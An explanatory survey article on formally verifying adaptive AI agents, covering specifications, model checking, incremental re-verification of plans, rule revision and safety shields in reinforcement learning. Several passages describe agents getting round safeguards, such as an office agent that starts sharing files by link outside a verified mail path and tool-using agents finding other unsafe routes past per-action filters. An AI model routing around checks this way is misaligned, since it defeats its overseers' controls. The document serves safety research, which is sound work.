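# Combining formal verification with adaptive policies to balance autonomy and safety in AI agents

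## What can be proved about an agent that keeps changing

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions on someone's behalf, such as reading files, sending messages or controlling a car. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system, or a model of it, behaves as required in every case the proof covers, whereas testing only gives evidence about the cases somebody tried. Engineers have formally verified chips, compilers and operating-system kernels, which change little once built. But agents often learn from experience and gain or lose permissions in the middle of a job, so a proof about an agent may no longer apply after it changes.

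Suppose a company's engineers have proved that its office paperwork agent never emails a file to anyone outside the company. The proof assumes that the agent sends files only through the company's mail program, and that the program accepts only addresses on a staff list. In March, an administrator adds an outside accountant to the list so that the agent can help with the audit. In April, the agent, which learns from what saves time, starts sharing files by web link instead. The proof is still valid, but its assumptions no longer hold.

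### The vocabulary of proof

A proof needs a *specification*, which is a precise statement, in logic or code, of what must always or never happen. An example is "if a message has a file attached, every recipient has a company address". "Never leak files" is too vague because it leaves unclear whether a link counts as a file.

An *invariant* is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it holds for as long as the system runs. "Every address on the staff list is a company address" is an invariant if the only way to add an address includes checking its domain. The administrator's edit in March did not include that check.

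Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe AI for CPS*, work through an example with physics in it (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning software that controls machinery). A car at position p moves at speed v towards an obstacle at position o. Its brakes slow it at rate B, but a disturbance can push it forward with an acceleration of up to d. The car must always have room to stop:

o − p > v² / (2(B − d))

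Braking preserves this condition. Accelerating preserves it only if the car would still have room to stop after speeding up until the controller's next decision, so the controller permits acceleration only then. For example, at 20 m/s, with brakes that slow the car at 6 m/s² and a disturbance of up to 1 m/s², the car needs more than 40 metres of clear road to brake immediately and more than 74.4 metres to accelerate at 2 m/s² for one second first. The proof covers every combination of speed, distance and disturbance, which test driving cannot do.

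*Model checking* suits systems with a limited number of states, because it searches every state the system can reach. The office agent's state might record whether it has opened a confidential file, whether it is writing to an outsider, and whether it has a manager's approval. That gives eight combinations, and the checker looks for a path to a forbidden one. Any path it finds is a counterexample, which engineers can use to find the fault. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) describe trying to prove that a control program would always return a satellite to its orbital path. The failed attempt exposed a bug. If a request to move elsewhere arrived while the satellite was recovering from a fuel leak, the program could try to steer to two places at once.

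An *SMT solver* (short for "satisfiability modulo theories") takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. Engineers therefore use it to look for a violation, such as an address outside the company that the mail rule accepts. If the rule accepts any address ending in the company's domain name, such an address exists, because an outsider can register a domain that puts a few extra letters in front of that name. If the rule also requires an @ sign directly before the name, the solver proves that no such address exists. Progent, a system in a later section, uses a solver to compare old permissions with new ones.

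A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of states, actions and, for each state and action, a fixed probability of reaching each possible next state. Suppose one in a hundred files sent to a badly kept project mailing list reaches an outsider. If the sends are independent, the chance of at least one leak in 100 sends is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A proof about an MDP may thus limit the probability of harm without ruling harm out. Fulton and Platzer want a proof to cover everything that can happen, however unlikely, unless a probabilistic answer is good enough for the job. They point out that a disturbance with a 5% chance may well occur on a long drive. This stricter standard gives the agent less freedom, since one remote possibility of harm is enough to forbid an action.

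Most of these examples concern things that must never happen. Computer scientists call such requirements *safety* properties. *Liveness* properties require that something eventually happens, for example that the agent sends the invoice. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal criterion for a safety property: once a sequence has violated it, every continuation of that sequence violates it too. For example, an agent that has sent a forbidden email cannot unsend it. Every violation therefore has a first bad step, and a monitor that sees each step in advance may be able to block it. Liveness violations have no such step, because an agent that has not sent the invoice by Tuesday may send it on Wednesday, and no finite record of its conduct shows that it never will. A deadline turns the requirement into a safety property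 ("Friday never ends with the invoice unsent"), but blocking actions still can't make the agent send the invoice.

Liveness also depends more on the outside world. Fisher and colleagues could not prove that their satellite stays on its path, because no program can rule out a broken fuel line. They did prove that whenever the program registers that the satellite is off its path, it adopts the goal of returning. They also proved that, even with irreparable thruster faults, the program eventually either registers the satellite as on its path for good or informs ground control. These guarantees cover the agent's choices but not their effects, on the grounds that no model of the real world is exact. They also don't cover learning, which the article mentions only as future work.

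### Two meanings of "policy"

In machine learning, a policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action; Fulton and Platzer define it as a mapping from states to actions. In computer security, a policy is a set of rules, held outside the program, about what the program may do. "The policy changed" can mean that the agent learned a new behaviour or that an administrator gave it new rights. This section calls the first kind a *behaviour policy* and the second a *permission policy*. The office agent's permission policy changed in March and its behaviour policy in April.

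Let A be the set of all actions the agent could attempt. In each state s, the behaviour policy picks one action from A, and the permission policy defines a subset of A called the *allowed set*, which contains the actions the agent can take in that state without being blocked, overridden or held for approval. The size of this set is a workable measure of autonomy. The car above, travelling at 20 m/s, has one allowed action (braking) when it is 60 metres from the obstacle and two when it is 100 metres away.

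Counting allowed actions is a crude measure, because the right to delete a database counts the same as the right to change a font. Comparisons are most reliable when one allowed set contains the other. A *narrowing* is a change to the permission policy that allows nothing new, and an *expansion* allows at least one new action. If a safety proof held for every choice the agent was allowed to make, it still holds after a narrowing, because the change only removes possible histories. This assumes that the system does not substitute a new action for the blocked one. An expansion can invalidate the proof. A narrowing can still cause harm by preventing the agent from finishing a task, such as sending an invoice after it loses access to the mail program.

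Narrowing an agent's allowed actions as far as possible leaves it with none. Such an agent satisfies every "never" specification on its actions, such as "never leak files", but it also does no work. A safety proof therefore means little without some account of what the agent can still get done.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, measures safety and task completion together using the *safe success rate*, the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly without violating the safety property. Blocking every action gives a score of zero, and blocking many can give a score close to it. In one study of agents that carried out transactions through software tools, stopping 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings. Dantas and colleagues attribute this to the agents finding other unsafe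 routes to the goal. Nobody has yet replicated the study, so the size of the effect could easily be different elsewhere. The explanation is still plausible, because a filter that judges actions one by one can miss harm that results from the whole sequence.

### What adapts, and when the proof runs

Three things can change after a proof is finished. The behaviour policy changes when the agent learns or makes a new plan, and the permission policy changes when a person or program rewrites the rules. The third is the model the proof relies on, which may describe the world (how well the brakes grip on a wet road) or the agent itself (how often it misreads an address).

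The proof can run before deployment, at each change to the agent, or at each action. A proof before deployment may take weeks, but it covers only the futures that somebody included in the model. A proof at each change covers the actual new version, but it must finish before that version takes effect, so the agent either waits or continues under the old rules. A check at each action must be quick, so it usually evaluates a short formula that a longer proof has justified in advance. Shields, for example, compare each proposed action with a verified model and block or replace the unsafe ones. Dantas and colleagues note that such a check cannot cover later actions that the agent has not yet generated.

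| What adapts | Proof before deployment | Proof at each change | Proof at each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | Show that the property holds whatever the agent learns to choose | Verify the new plan or controller before it runs | Test each proposed action against a verified model |
| Permission policy | Show that every set of rules the system could adopt is safe | Compare the new rules with the old ones or with a fixed specification | Test each action against the rules now in force |
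| Model of the world or the agent | Prove the property for a whole range of models | Redo the proof when measurements alter the model | Test whether the latest observation still fits the model |

Dantas and colleagues sort the literature on language-model agents in a similar way. Of the 38 studies they reviewed, 15 verify before execution, 8 during it and 6 afterwards, and the rest don't verify at a definite time. The table leaves out checks made after execution because they help with audits but come too late to prevent harm. Dantas and colleagues have no separate category for a proof that is rerun whenever the agent or its rules change.

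One system can fall into several categories. Fulton and Platzer prove the car's safety once, before deployment, and derive from that proof a formula that a computer can evaluate at every step. A learning algorithm then chooses freely among the actions for which the formula is true. Its policy can keep changing without a new proof because it can choose only from these actions.

The guarantee holds only if the equations for the car's motion are accurate. A second formula tests this after each step. When the test fails, the algorithm lets the learner try any action. This is uncomfortable because the learner has the most freedom when the proof no longer applies, but a proof based on a wrong model can't reliably show which actions to forbid. A refined version also rewards the learner for reducing the gap between predicted and observed motion. In experiments, this quickly brought the learner back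 to states where the model was accurate, though no theorem guarantees that it will.

### Why the proof usually stops short of the language model

Many current agents choose their actions with a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text one *token*, or word fragment, at a time. A proof that the model's own behaviour policy is safe would be ideal, but nobody can yet produce one for a property like "never emails files outside the company".

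The first difficulty is the number of possible inputs. A verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try every input, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that the number of inputs grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token inputs.

It helps, up to a point, to look inside the network, where verifiers can follow whole ranges of inputs through the layers at once. But in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note that the problem is NP-complete even for networks built from very simple units, so no known method is fast in every case. They add that in practice the limit is GPU memory. Language models commonly have billions of parameters, but according to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), tools that check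 networks for hidden backdoors run out of time or give bounds too loose to use beyond roughly ten million.

Researchers can interpret a layer of a model by studying a simplified stand-in for it. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves bounds on how far such a stand-in can differ from the original layer when the input varies. The proofs cover individual layers, mainly of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the verifiers do not yet scale to the full model.

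Nazeri and colleagues work with state-of-the-art models but study a narrower problem, the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They explore part of the tree of possible answers and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones they find. This sum can't exceed the true probability of harm, so it is a proven lower bound. For an upper bound they rely on statistics instead. Even after 1,000 harmless answers in a row, that bound is about 0.5% at 99% confidence.

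Most work therefore verifies something around the model. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, observe that methods at this scale certify "wrappers, distributions, tests, or traces", not the network's own computation. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) verifies the wrapper. It treats the LLM as an adversary that might attempt anything, and proves properties of the scripts and the dispatch code between the model and its tools.

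For the office agent, this means the engineers prove that the mail program never sends a file to an outsider, whatever the model requests, instead of trying to prove that the model never attempts it. The proof still holds if the company retrains or replaces the model. But it covers only the mail program, and the links that the agent began sharing in April don't pass through that program.

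## Agents that re-verify their plans after each change

Large language models are too big to verify, but some agents follow a plan short enough for a model checker to search completely, and to search again each time the agent changes it. Diana Gordon developed this approach at the US Naval Research Laboratory in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000). Gordon wanted agents to be adaptive, predictable and timely at once. Learning makes an agent harder to predict, and formal verification can make it predictable again, but verification takes time and an agent in the field has to respond quickly.

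The title refers to Isaac Asimov's First Law of robotics, a fictional rule that a robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm. Gordon considered the law too general to implement and proposed testable specifications instead, such as "Never delete a user's file".

### Two rovers and a lander

Each agent's plan is a *finite-state automaton*, a finite set of states connected by edges. Each state represents a subtask and lists the actions the agent may take there. Each edge has a condition about what the agent and its partners have just done, and these conditions determine the next state. The plan doesn't specify how the agent picks an action from the list, so a proof about the plan covers every choice the agent could make. The plan determines the agent's allowed set, but the agent can rewrite the plan.

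In Gordon's main example, a far rover collects samples on another planet and delivers them to an intermediary rover, which takes them to a lander. The lander can receive samples, transmit data to Earth or pause. The rovers have two states each and the lander has three, so the three plans combine into a joint plan with 12 states. The agents must satisfy two properties:

- P1: the intermediary rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting.
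- P2: whenever the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives.

P1 is an *Invariance* property, Gordon's term for a requirement that some action or combination of actions never happens. P2 is a *Response* property, which requires that a trigger is always followed eventually by a response. In the previous section's terms, P1 is a safety property and P2 is a liveness property. A model checker confirmed that the original plans satisfied both, which would be hard to check by eye even with 12 states.

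Before deployment, engineers write the plans, or an evolutionary algorithm generates them in simulation. A model checker then verifies them, and any plan that fails needs repair. In the field, an agent may adapt its plan to unexpected events, one small change at a time. The agent with the most computing power, here the lander, re-verifies the result. If the new plan fails, the agent tries a different change or repairs the plan, and the lander verifies it again.

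### Changes that need no new proof

The fastest check is one that the agent can skip. Gordon calls a learning operator (a type of change to the plan) safe for a property if the property is certain to survive the change. Deleting an edge is a narrowing, and it is safe for every property. If L(S) is the set of all action sequences that a plan S permits, the plan S′ left after the deletion permits no new ones:

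L(S′) ⊆ L(S)

The original proof therefore still applies. For example, if the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander can delete the transmit action from its plan without a new check.

Deleting an edge can't violate a Response property, even if that edge was the only route from a trigger to its response, because the sequences that used the route disappear from the plan. However, L(S) contains only infinite sequences, so a plan with a dead end could pass even though it leaves the agent stuck between trigger and response. Gordon therefore assumes that the learner always keeps a next state for whatever the agents may do. The learner also has to check that the new plan still permits some sequence, since an empty plan satisfies every property.

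Other operators are safe only for Invariance properties. The *stay* operator redirects an edge so that the agent remains in its current state, as when a rover gets stuck at the lander and has to wait there. In a single plan, this makes no new action or state reachable, so any forbidden action that was unreachable remains unreachable.

A Response property can fail after the same change. Suppose the property requires every action *a* to be followed eventually by *d*. In Gordon's counterexample, action *b* takes the agent to state 2, where *a* takes it to state 3 and *d* is then certain to follow. The stay operator redirects *a* back to state 2. The agent can now perform *b* and then repeat *a* forever without performing *d*, even though both actions were already possible before the change.

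| Learning operators | Invariance, one plan | Response, one plan | Invariance, separate plans | Response, separate plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an edge, restrict its condition (*specialise*), or delete an action from a state | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Move a condition to an edge that already exists (*delete+generalise*, *specialise+generalise*), or *stay* | Safe | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
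| Add an edge, widen its condition (*generalise*), add an action, or move a condition to a new edge | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

The columns for one plan also apply to a team that shares a single joint plan. When each agent keeps its own plan, a harmless-looking change to one can allow new combinations of states. Suppose the lander uses the stay operator to remain in its transmitting state where it would previously have switched to receiving. The intermediary rover can now enter its delivering state while the lander is still transmitting. The rover can only deliver in that state, so if the lander transmits at the same time, they violate P1. Gordon cites a real case from 1991, when AT&T tried to relieve an electricity shortage in New York by connecting its own generators to the local grid. The grid overloaded, AT&T lost power, and the resulting communications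 failure shut down air travel across the country.

The operators in the top row are all narrowings, so an agent that used only those would never need another proof but could never learn to do anything new.

### Checking only what changed

Re-verification can still reuse most of the earlier work. Gordon's general incremental algorithm updates only the affected entries of the joint plan. It then restarts the search from the joint states where the change applies, skipping any that the original search never reached. From those states, it first follows only the changed action. For example, if the lander changes what it does after pausing, the search starts from at most four of the 12 joint states. Nothing before the change can have become unsafe, so the algorithm only has to search what comes after it. In the worst case, it has to search the whole plan again and saves no work.

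*Generalising* an edge means letting it accept an extra action. Checking this change in a single plan requires no search. For an Invariance property, the algorithm tests whether the extra action is forbidden. For a Response property, it checks that the extra action is not a trigger. If the edge's existing actions count as responses, the extra action must be a response too. These tests never approve an unsafe change, but they reject some safe ones, for example when the response would have come later anyway.

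*Learning to Formulate* (2026), a paper on the joint design of hardware and software for AI, states as a theorem the general principle that a system may keep an old proof as long as nothing the proof depends on has changed. This requires a complete record of what depends on what, with no circular dependencies.

Gordon timed the algorithms on random plans for three agents with 25 or 45 states each, so the larger joint plans had 45³ = 91,125 states. All the plans satisfied their property at the start, because Gordon had blocked every action that could violate it. The program then made a random change and re-verified the plan with each algorithm. There were five Invariance and five Response properties with six runs each, so every average covers 30 runs. These are the averages for the larger plans, including the time to rebuild the joint plan where necessary:

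| Change and property | Method | Full check | Incremental check | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change, Invariance | General algorithm | 0.40 s | 0.0018 s | 230× |
| Any change, Response | General algorithm | 0.77 s | 0.093 s | 8× |
| Generalised edge, Invariance | Special test | 0.21 s | 0.000002 s | 100,000× |
| Generalised edge, Response | General algorithm | 2,871 s | 2,424 s | 1.2× |
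| Generalised edge, Response | Special test | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s | 480 million× |

Gordon's headline claim of a half-billion-fold speedup comes from the last row, but it would be misleading to treat that gain as typical. The full check took 48 minutes because it listed every violation, and the changes had introduced an average of about 12,550 per run. An agent needs to find only one violation to reject a change. In the second row, where no violations occurred, the full check took 0.77 seconds. That row covers a different kind of change, but it suggests a speedup closer to 100,000-fold when there are no violations.

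The special test for Response properties also rejected 22 of the 30 changes to the larger plans, including 15 of the 23 that were harmless. The agent therefore gains speed but loses much of its freedom to adapt. Gordon argues that the agent can try a long series of other changes in less time than one full check would take. That works if one of them is as useful as the rejected change.

Such speedups depend on the plan being a table in which one change alters one entry. Speedups for neural networks have been much smaller. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a verifier that runs up to 1.9 times faster by recording which combinations of neuron behaviour are impossible and skipping them in later checks. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, found that for some networks, reusing intermediate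 results is very unlikely to save any time. Their method was on average 1.13 times faster than an existing reuse technique. Both methods handle a series of related questions about the same network, which is presumably easier than re-verifying a network after further training.

### What Gordon left open

Gordon's cycle includes a repair step, but the paper gives no method for it. A failed check can produce a counterexample, and the agent can always return to its old plan and try another change. The paper leaves to future work how to repair a plan while keeping what the agent has learned.

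The number of agents is a harder limit because the joint state space grows exponentially with it. A fourth agent with 45 states would raise the total from 91,125 to about 4.1 million, and ten such agents would have about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ joint states. The incremental algorithms reduce the work after a change, but the first proof still has to cover the joint plan. After that, deletions and restrictions avoid the problem because they are safe to make without rebuilding the joint plan.

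The method also can't handle probabilities or deadlines. P2 guarantees that the lander eventually receives the samples, but sets no time limit. The proofs assume that agents correctly observe what their partners do, or hear about it from them. A rover that misses a message may move to the wrong state even though its plan is correct.

### Finite rules in 2026

*Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision* (Garrone, 2026) addresses the repair step for present-day business agents. The controller, which chooses the agent's actions, is a finite set of symbolic rules. Explicit tests diagnose failures, and a log records explanations. Each type of failure has a predefined edit that adds, deletes or reprioritizes a rule. The repaired controller must then pass a check on simulation runs held back for this purpose, or on copies of the same starting situation.

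Garrone tried this on a simplified simulation of a business managing its stock with limited money. No single edit could repair the failures caused by a lack of resources. Some other edits helped, but the procedure rejected them because the controller still missed a threshold or broke a guardrail. In the one successful repair, a single edit corrected orders that had swung too much after a rule that smoothed them was removed. This case shows that Gordon's result about deletions does not carry over to rules in general, because deleting a rule may remove a restraint, while deleting an edge from a plan only removes options.

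Keeping the rules finite makes failures easier to locate and edits easier to compare. Although the title includes the word "verification", the procedure uses testing and does not provide a proof.

Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026), in *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, combine rule revision with formal proof. A language model writes the controller as an ordered list of rules. Before each run in a new environment, the model checker PRISM verifies the list on an MDP of that environment. (ActGov and VEPA, covered in a later section, also check rules that a language model has rewritten before putting them to use.)

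In the main tests, an agent visits three goals in order on a grid map while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise slips to one side. The agent must, for example, reach each goal with probability at least 0.8 and avoid the obstacle on each leg with probability at least 0.7. Gordon's method could not express probabilistic requirements like these.

A program called the adaptation manager keeps the current rule list if it passes on the new map. Otherwise, the manager looks for a list in its library that passes, and if there is none, it prompts the language model for a new one. If no new list passes either, the manager postpones the run by default. In one example, the current list's worst-case probability of reaching the second goal before the third was 0.793, below the required 0.8. The new list reached 0.822, so the manager used it and added it to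 the library.

To guide repairs, the language model also receives the states where runs are most likely to go wrong, the rule responsible and the risk of each action. In one case, a rule allowed moves that could make the agent slip into the obstacle, so the model added a condition to exclude them. A separate program then tries small edits, such as dropping a rule or swapping two, and keeps those that bring the list closer to meeting its requirements. With Claude Haiku 5.5 as the language model, the resulting lists passed on 91% of unseen random maps, compared with 77% when the model started afresh each time without feedback. The best controller trained by conventional machine learning also reached 77%. No controller passed on long games of Pac-Man.

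Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, while generating a new one took 808 seconds, so reuse saves a lot of time. The initial library covered about 85% of runs in three hand-picked sequences and 95% in randomly drawn ones. Unlike Gordon's algorithms, PRISM checks the whole model each time. Arya and colleagues mention incremental verification as future work.

The agent gets little freedom during a run. A rule may allow several moves, but the manager deploys a version that permits only one in each state, chosen by a fixed order of preference. The guarantees also require an exact model of the environment. If the floor is more slippery than the model assumes, a list that passed at 0.822 may fall below 0.8 even though its rules haven't changed.

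## Shields that block unsafe actions while an agent learns

The agents in the previous section need a new check whenever their plan or rules change. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour policy after almost every step, so checking each new version would take too long. A *shield* makes these checks unnecessary. Before training starts, a program uses a model of the environment to work out which actions are safe in each state, and the shield blocks all others. As with Fulton and Platzer's car, the agent can then learn to choose any allowed action without a new proof.

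Computer scientists proposed shields for other kinds of software in 2015. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted them to agents that learn.

### A game against the environment

One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes an inflow valve and has to learn which water levels save the most heating energy. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out at any time. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Alshiekh and colleagues write these requirements in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), in which G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". With one step per second, the rule for closing the valve is:

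G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for two more seconds.

A program translates the specification into an automaton that tracks whether the system has broken a rule. Another automaton, the *abstraction*, describes how the water level can change. It leaves out energy use and contains no probabilities. Together, the two automata form a 602-state game between the agent and the environment. In each round, the environment picks any water level that the abstraction permits, and the agent responds with an action. The agent loses if the system ever breaks a rule.

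The *winning region* is the set of states from which the agent can always avoid breaking a rule, whatever the environment does. To find it, the program starts with every state that breaks no rule. It then removes any state where the environment can force the agent out of the set, and repeats this until no such states remain. The shield allows an action only if it leads to a state in the winning region. Being in that region is therefore an invariant, and the agent always has at least one allowed action.

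For the tank, the shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds. If it opens at 94 litres, and 2 litres flow in each second while nothing flows out, the level reaches 100, which the specification forbids. A filter that looked only one second ahead would detect the danger too late to close the valve.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield never blocks more than it has to. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, the action could lead to a violation that the agent could no longer prevent. A vaguer abstraction makes the shield block more actions, because it has to guard against more possibilities. A wrong abstraction invalidates the proof. For example, if a faulty pipe lets in 3 litres per second, the tank can overflow even though the shield works as designed.

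### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before each decision. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield requires no changes to the agent, so engineers can add one after training. The agent can also give the shield a ranked list of actions, and the shield selects the highest-ranked safe one.

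Replacing an action makes it unclear what the agent should learn from the result. If the shield changes "accelerate" to "brake", the training program can penalize the agent for choosing to accelerate, or it can credit acceleration with the reward from braking. Crediting acceleration is harmless while the shield is active, but the agent may come to prefer unsafe actions. Penalties discourage unsafe actions but don't guarantee that the final policy avoids them. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, add that corrections may bias what the agent learns, while a preemptive shield works only with learning algorithms that can accept a list of permitted actions. They also let the designer choose a replacement action in advance, such as braking, which is similar to the backup controllers in a later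 section.

Any algorithm that converges to the best policy in ordinary MDPs also converges under a shield, to the best policy that the shield permits, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. Alshiekh and colleagues attach two conditions to this result. First, the learner must see the shield's internal state as well as the environment's, unless the environment's current state already determines which actions are safe. In the tank, for example, the agent may close the valve only if the valve has been open for three seconds, which the agent can't tell from the water level alone. Second, if a post-posed shield substitutes an action that the agent didn't rank, it must always choose with the same probabilities in the same situation. Otherwise the effects of an action would change during training.

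In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block in a 480-by-480-pixel area. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were less than 60 pixels from a wall, and it took 2 seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the simulation. The shielded car also learned faster, probably because each crash would have sent it back to the start. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent learns, so it held even though the car learned with a neural network, which generally has no convergence guarantee even without a shield. Shields don't always speed up learning, though. In the Atari submarine game *Seaquest*, a shield prevented violations but made no difference to performance.

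### Shields that permit some risk

The shields described so far block an action if it could lead to an unavoidable violation, however improbable. A robot that can slip on every tile may have no safe action left. *Probabilistic shields* therefore tolerate a limited risk. The one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) relies on an MDP of the environment. A model checker calculates each action's lowest achievable risk, meaning the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then makes the safest possible choices:

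risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × minrisk(s′)

The sum covers every state s′ that can follow, and minrisk(s′) is the lowest risk achievable from there.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a corridor, a ramp or a loading bay, with lowest achievable risks of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30. The shield can block any action whose risk exceeds a fixed limit, or it can allow an action only if δ × risk(action) ≤ risk(safest action), where δ is between 0 and 1. Raising δ makes the second rule stricter, from allowing every action at 0 to allowing only the safest at 1.

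| Rule | Corridor (0.02) | Ramp (0.05) | Loading bay (0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 0.10 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Fixed limit of 0.03 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Fixed limit of 0.01 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| δ = 0.5 (up to twice the lowest risk) | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| δ = 0.25 (up to four times the lowest risk) | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

A fixed limit of 0.01 leaves the robot with no permitted action. In such states, Pranger and Könighofer's tool falls back on the least risky action, so the robot takes the corridor even though it exceeds the limit. The relative rule always permits at least one action, but it allows more risk as the safest action gets riskier. If the safest route had a risk of 0.20, a δ of 0.25 would allow routes with a risk of up to 0.80. If the safest route had no risk, the rule would block every risky route for any δ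 above zero.

### Small risks that add up

The calculation assumes that the agent makes the safest choices after the current action, but the shield doesn't force it to, so the agent may take another permitted risk at the next step. Suppose every step offers a completely safe action and a shortcut with a 1% chance of an accident. If the agent took only safe actions after a shortcut, its total risk would be 1%, so a shield with a 1% limit always allows the shortcut. If the agent takes 100 shortcuts and the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one accident is about 63%, even though the shield enforces its limit at every step.

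Many shields also save time by calculating the risk over a limited number of future steps. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tests how far ahead a shield needs to look. In one test, the agent chooses between two roads that each take 100 steps. One is safe, while the other gives a higher reward but can end in an accident. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road and 40.1% of its trips were unsafe, the same as without a shield. With 100 steps or more, no trips were unsafe, and the average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. The program in this paper also rebuilds the shield as the agent's experience improves its estimates of the probabilities. The next section covers a related approach.

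The trade-off was more gradual in a test near a gravity well. Extending the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps cut unsafe trips from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also cut the average reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

Looking further ahead improves each decision but doesn't limit the total risk of many decisions. A shield that remembers the risk the agent has already taken could help, but Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that even such a shield can't always keep the total risk within a limit while leaving every safe behaviour policy unchanged. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment with only five states where no shield can do both.

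Suppose the limit on accident risk is 50% and a coin toss sends the agent to room A or room B. Each room has a safe button and a button that certainly causes an accident. An agent that would press the bad button in only one of the rooms has a total risk of 50%, which is acceptable, but an agent that would press it in both has a risk of 100%. When the agent tries to press the bad button in room A, the shield cannot determine what the agent would have done in room B. If the shield allows the bad button in both rooms, the total risk can reach 100%. If it blocks the button in either room, it interferes with an agent that would press it only there and was therefore within the limit. The problem disappears when the limit is zero, because then the bad button is unacceptable in either room.

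Heck and colleagues settle for shields that are safe and can't allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the example, such a shield might allow the bad button in room A and block it in room B. Their online version starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds the choices the agent tried to make, as long as the worst total risk stays within the limit. A useless choice added early may leave too little of the risk limit for a useful one later. Updating the shield during an episode can break the safety guarantee even if every version of the shield is safe on its own.

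In a simulated drone delivery with a 20% risk limit, the online shield allowed 53.8% of a reward-seeking agent's choices and kept the total risk at 16.0%. A shield that blocked all avoidable risk allowed 20.7% of choices. A per-step shield blocked nothing, and the risk was 24.0%. On a power-management task with a 1% limit, the per-step shield again blocked nothing, and the risk reached 47.9%. The online shield kept the risk at 1.0% but allowed only slightly more choices than the shield that blocked all avoidable risk (79.0% against 77.1%).

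### When nobody knows the probabilities

The main objection to shields is that all these guarantees depend on a correct model. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of their approach but argue that it is unavoidable, because nobody can tell which actions are safe without some description of how the environment behaves. That is a reasonable defence of their own shields, whose abstractions describe only which events are possible. A probabilistic shield also requires the probability of each event, and an engineer who estimates these probabilities from data will get some of them wrong.

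*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with a range. Suppose an action caused 4 accidents in 100 trials. The estimate is 4%, but the 95% confidence interval, calculated with the Clopper–Pearson method used in the paper, runs from 1.1% to 9.9%. If the limit is 5%, a shield that uses the estimate allows the action, while a robust shield uses the top of the range, 9.9%, and blocks it. After 400 accidents in 10,000 trials, the estimate is still 4%, but the interval has narrowed to between 3.6% and 4.4%, so the robust shield also allows the action. The paper's actual intervals have to be wider than these because the chosen confidence level must hold for all of them at once.

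An MDP with such ranges is called a *robust MDP*. As with the water tank, the program treats it as a game, in which an adversary picks the worst probabilities that the ranges permit. The shield limits the total risk with a *violation budget* y, the probability of a violation that the agent may still incur. At the start, y is the overall limit p. With each action, the agent also declares what budget it wants to have in each state that could come next. The shield accepts the action if the average of these budgets is no more than y, even under the worst probabilities:

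max Σ P(s′) × budget(s′) ≤ y

The maximum is over all probabilities P within the ranges, and no state may receive a budget below its lowest achievable worst-case risk.

In the example with the two rooms, y is 0.5. The agent can assign a budget of 1 to room A and 0 to room B, or the reverse. It can also assign 0.5 to each room and then press the bad button with probability 0.5. But the shield rejects an agent that would always press the bad button, because that agent needs a budget of 1 in both rooms, which averages 1. This is consistent with the impossibility proof by Heck and colleagues, which concerns shields that see only the agent's choices along the path it takes, whereas here the agent has to commit to a split before the coin lands.

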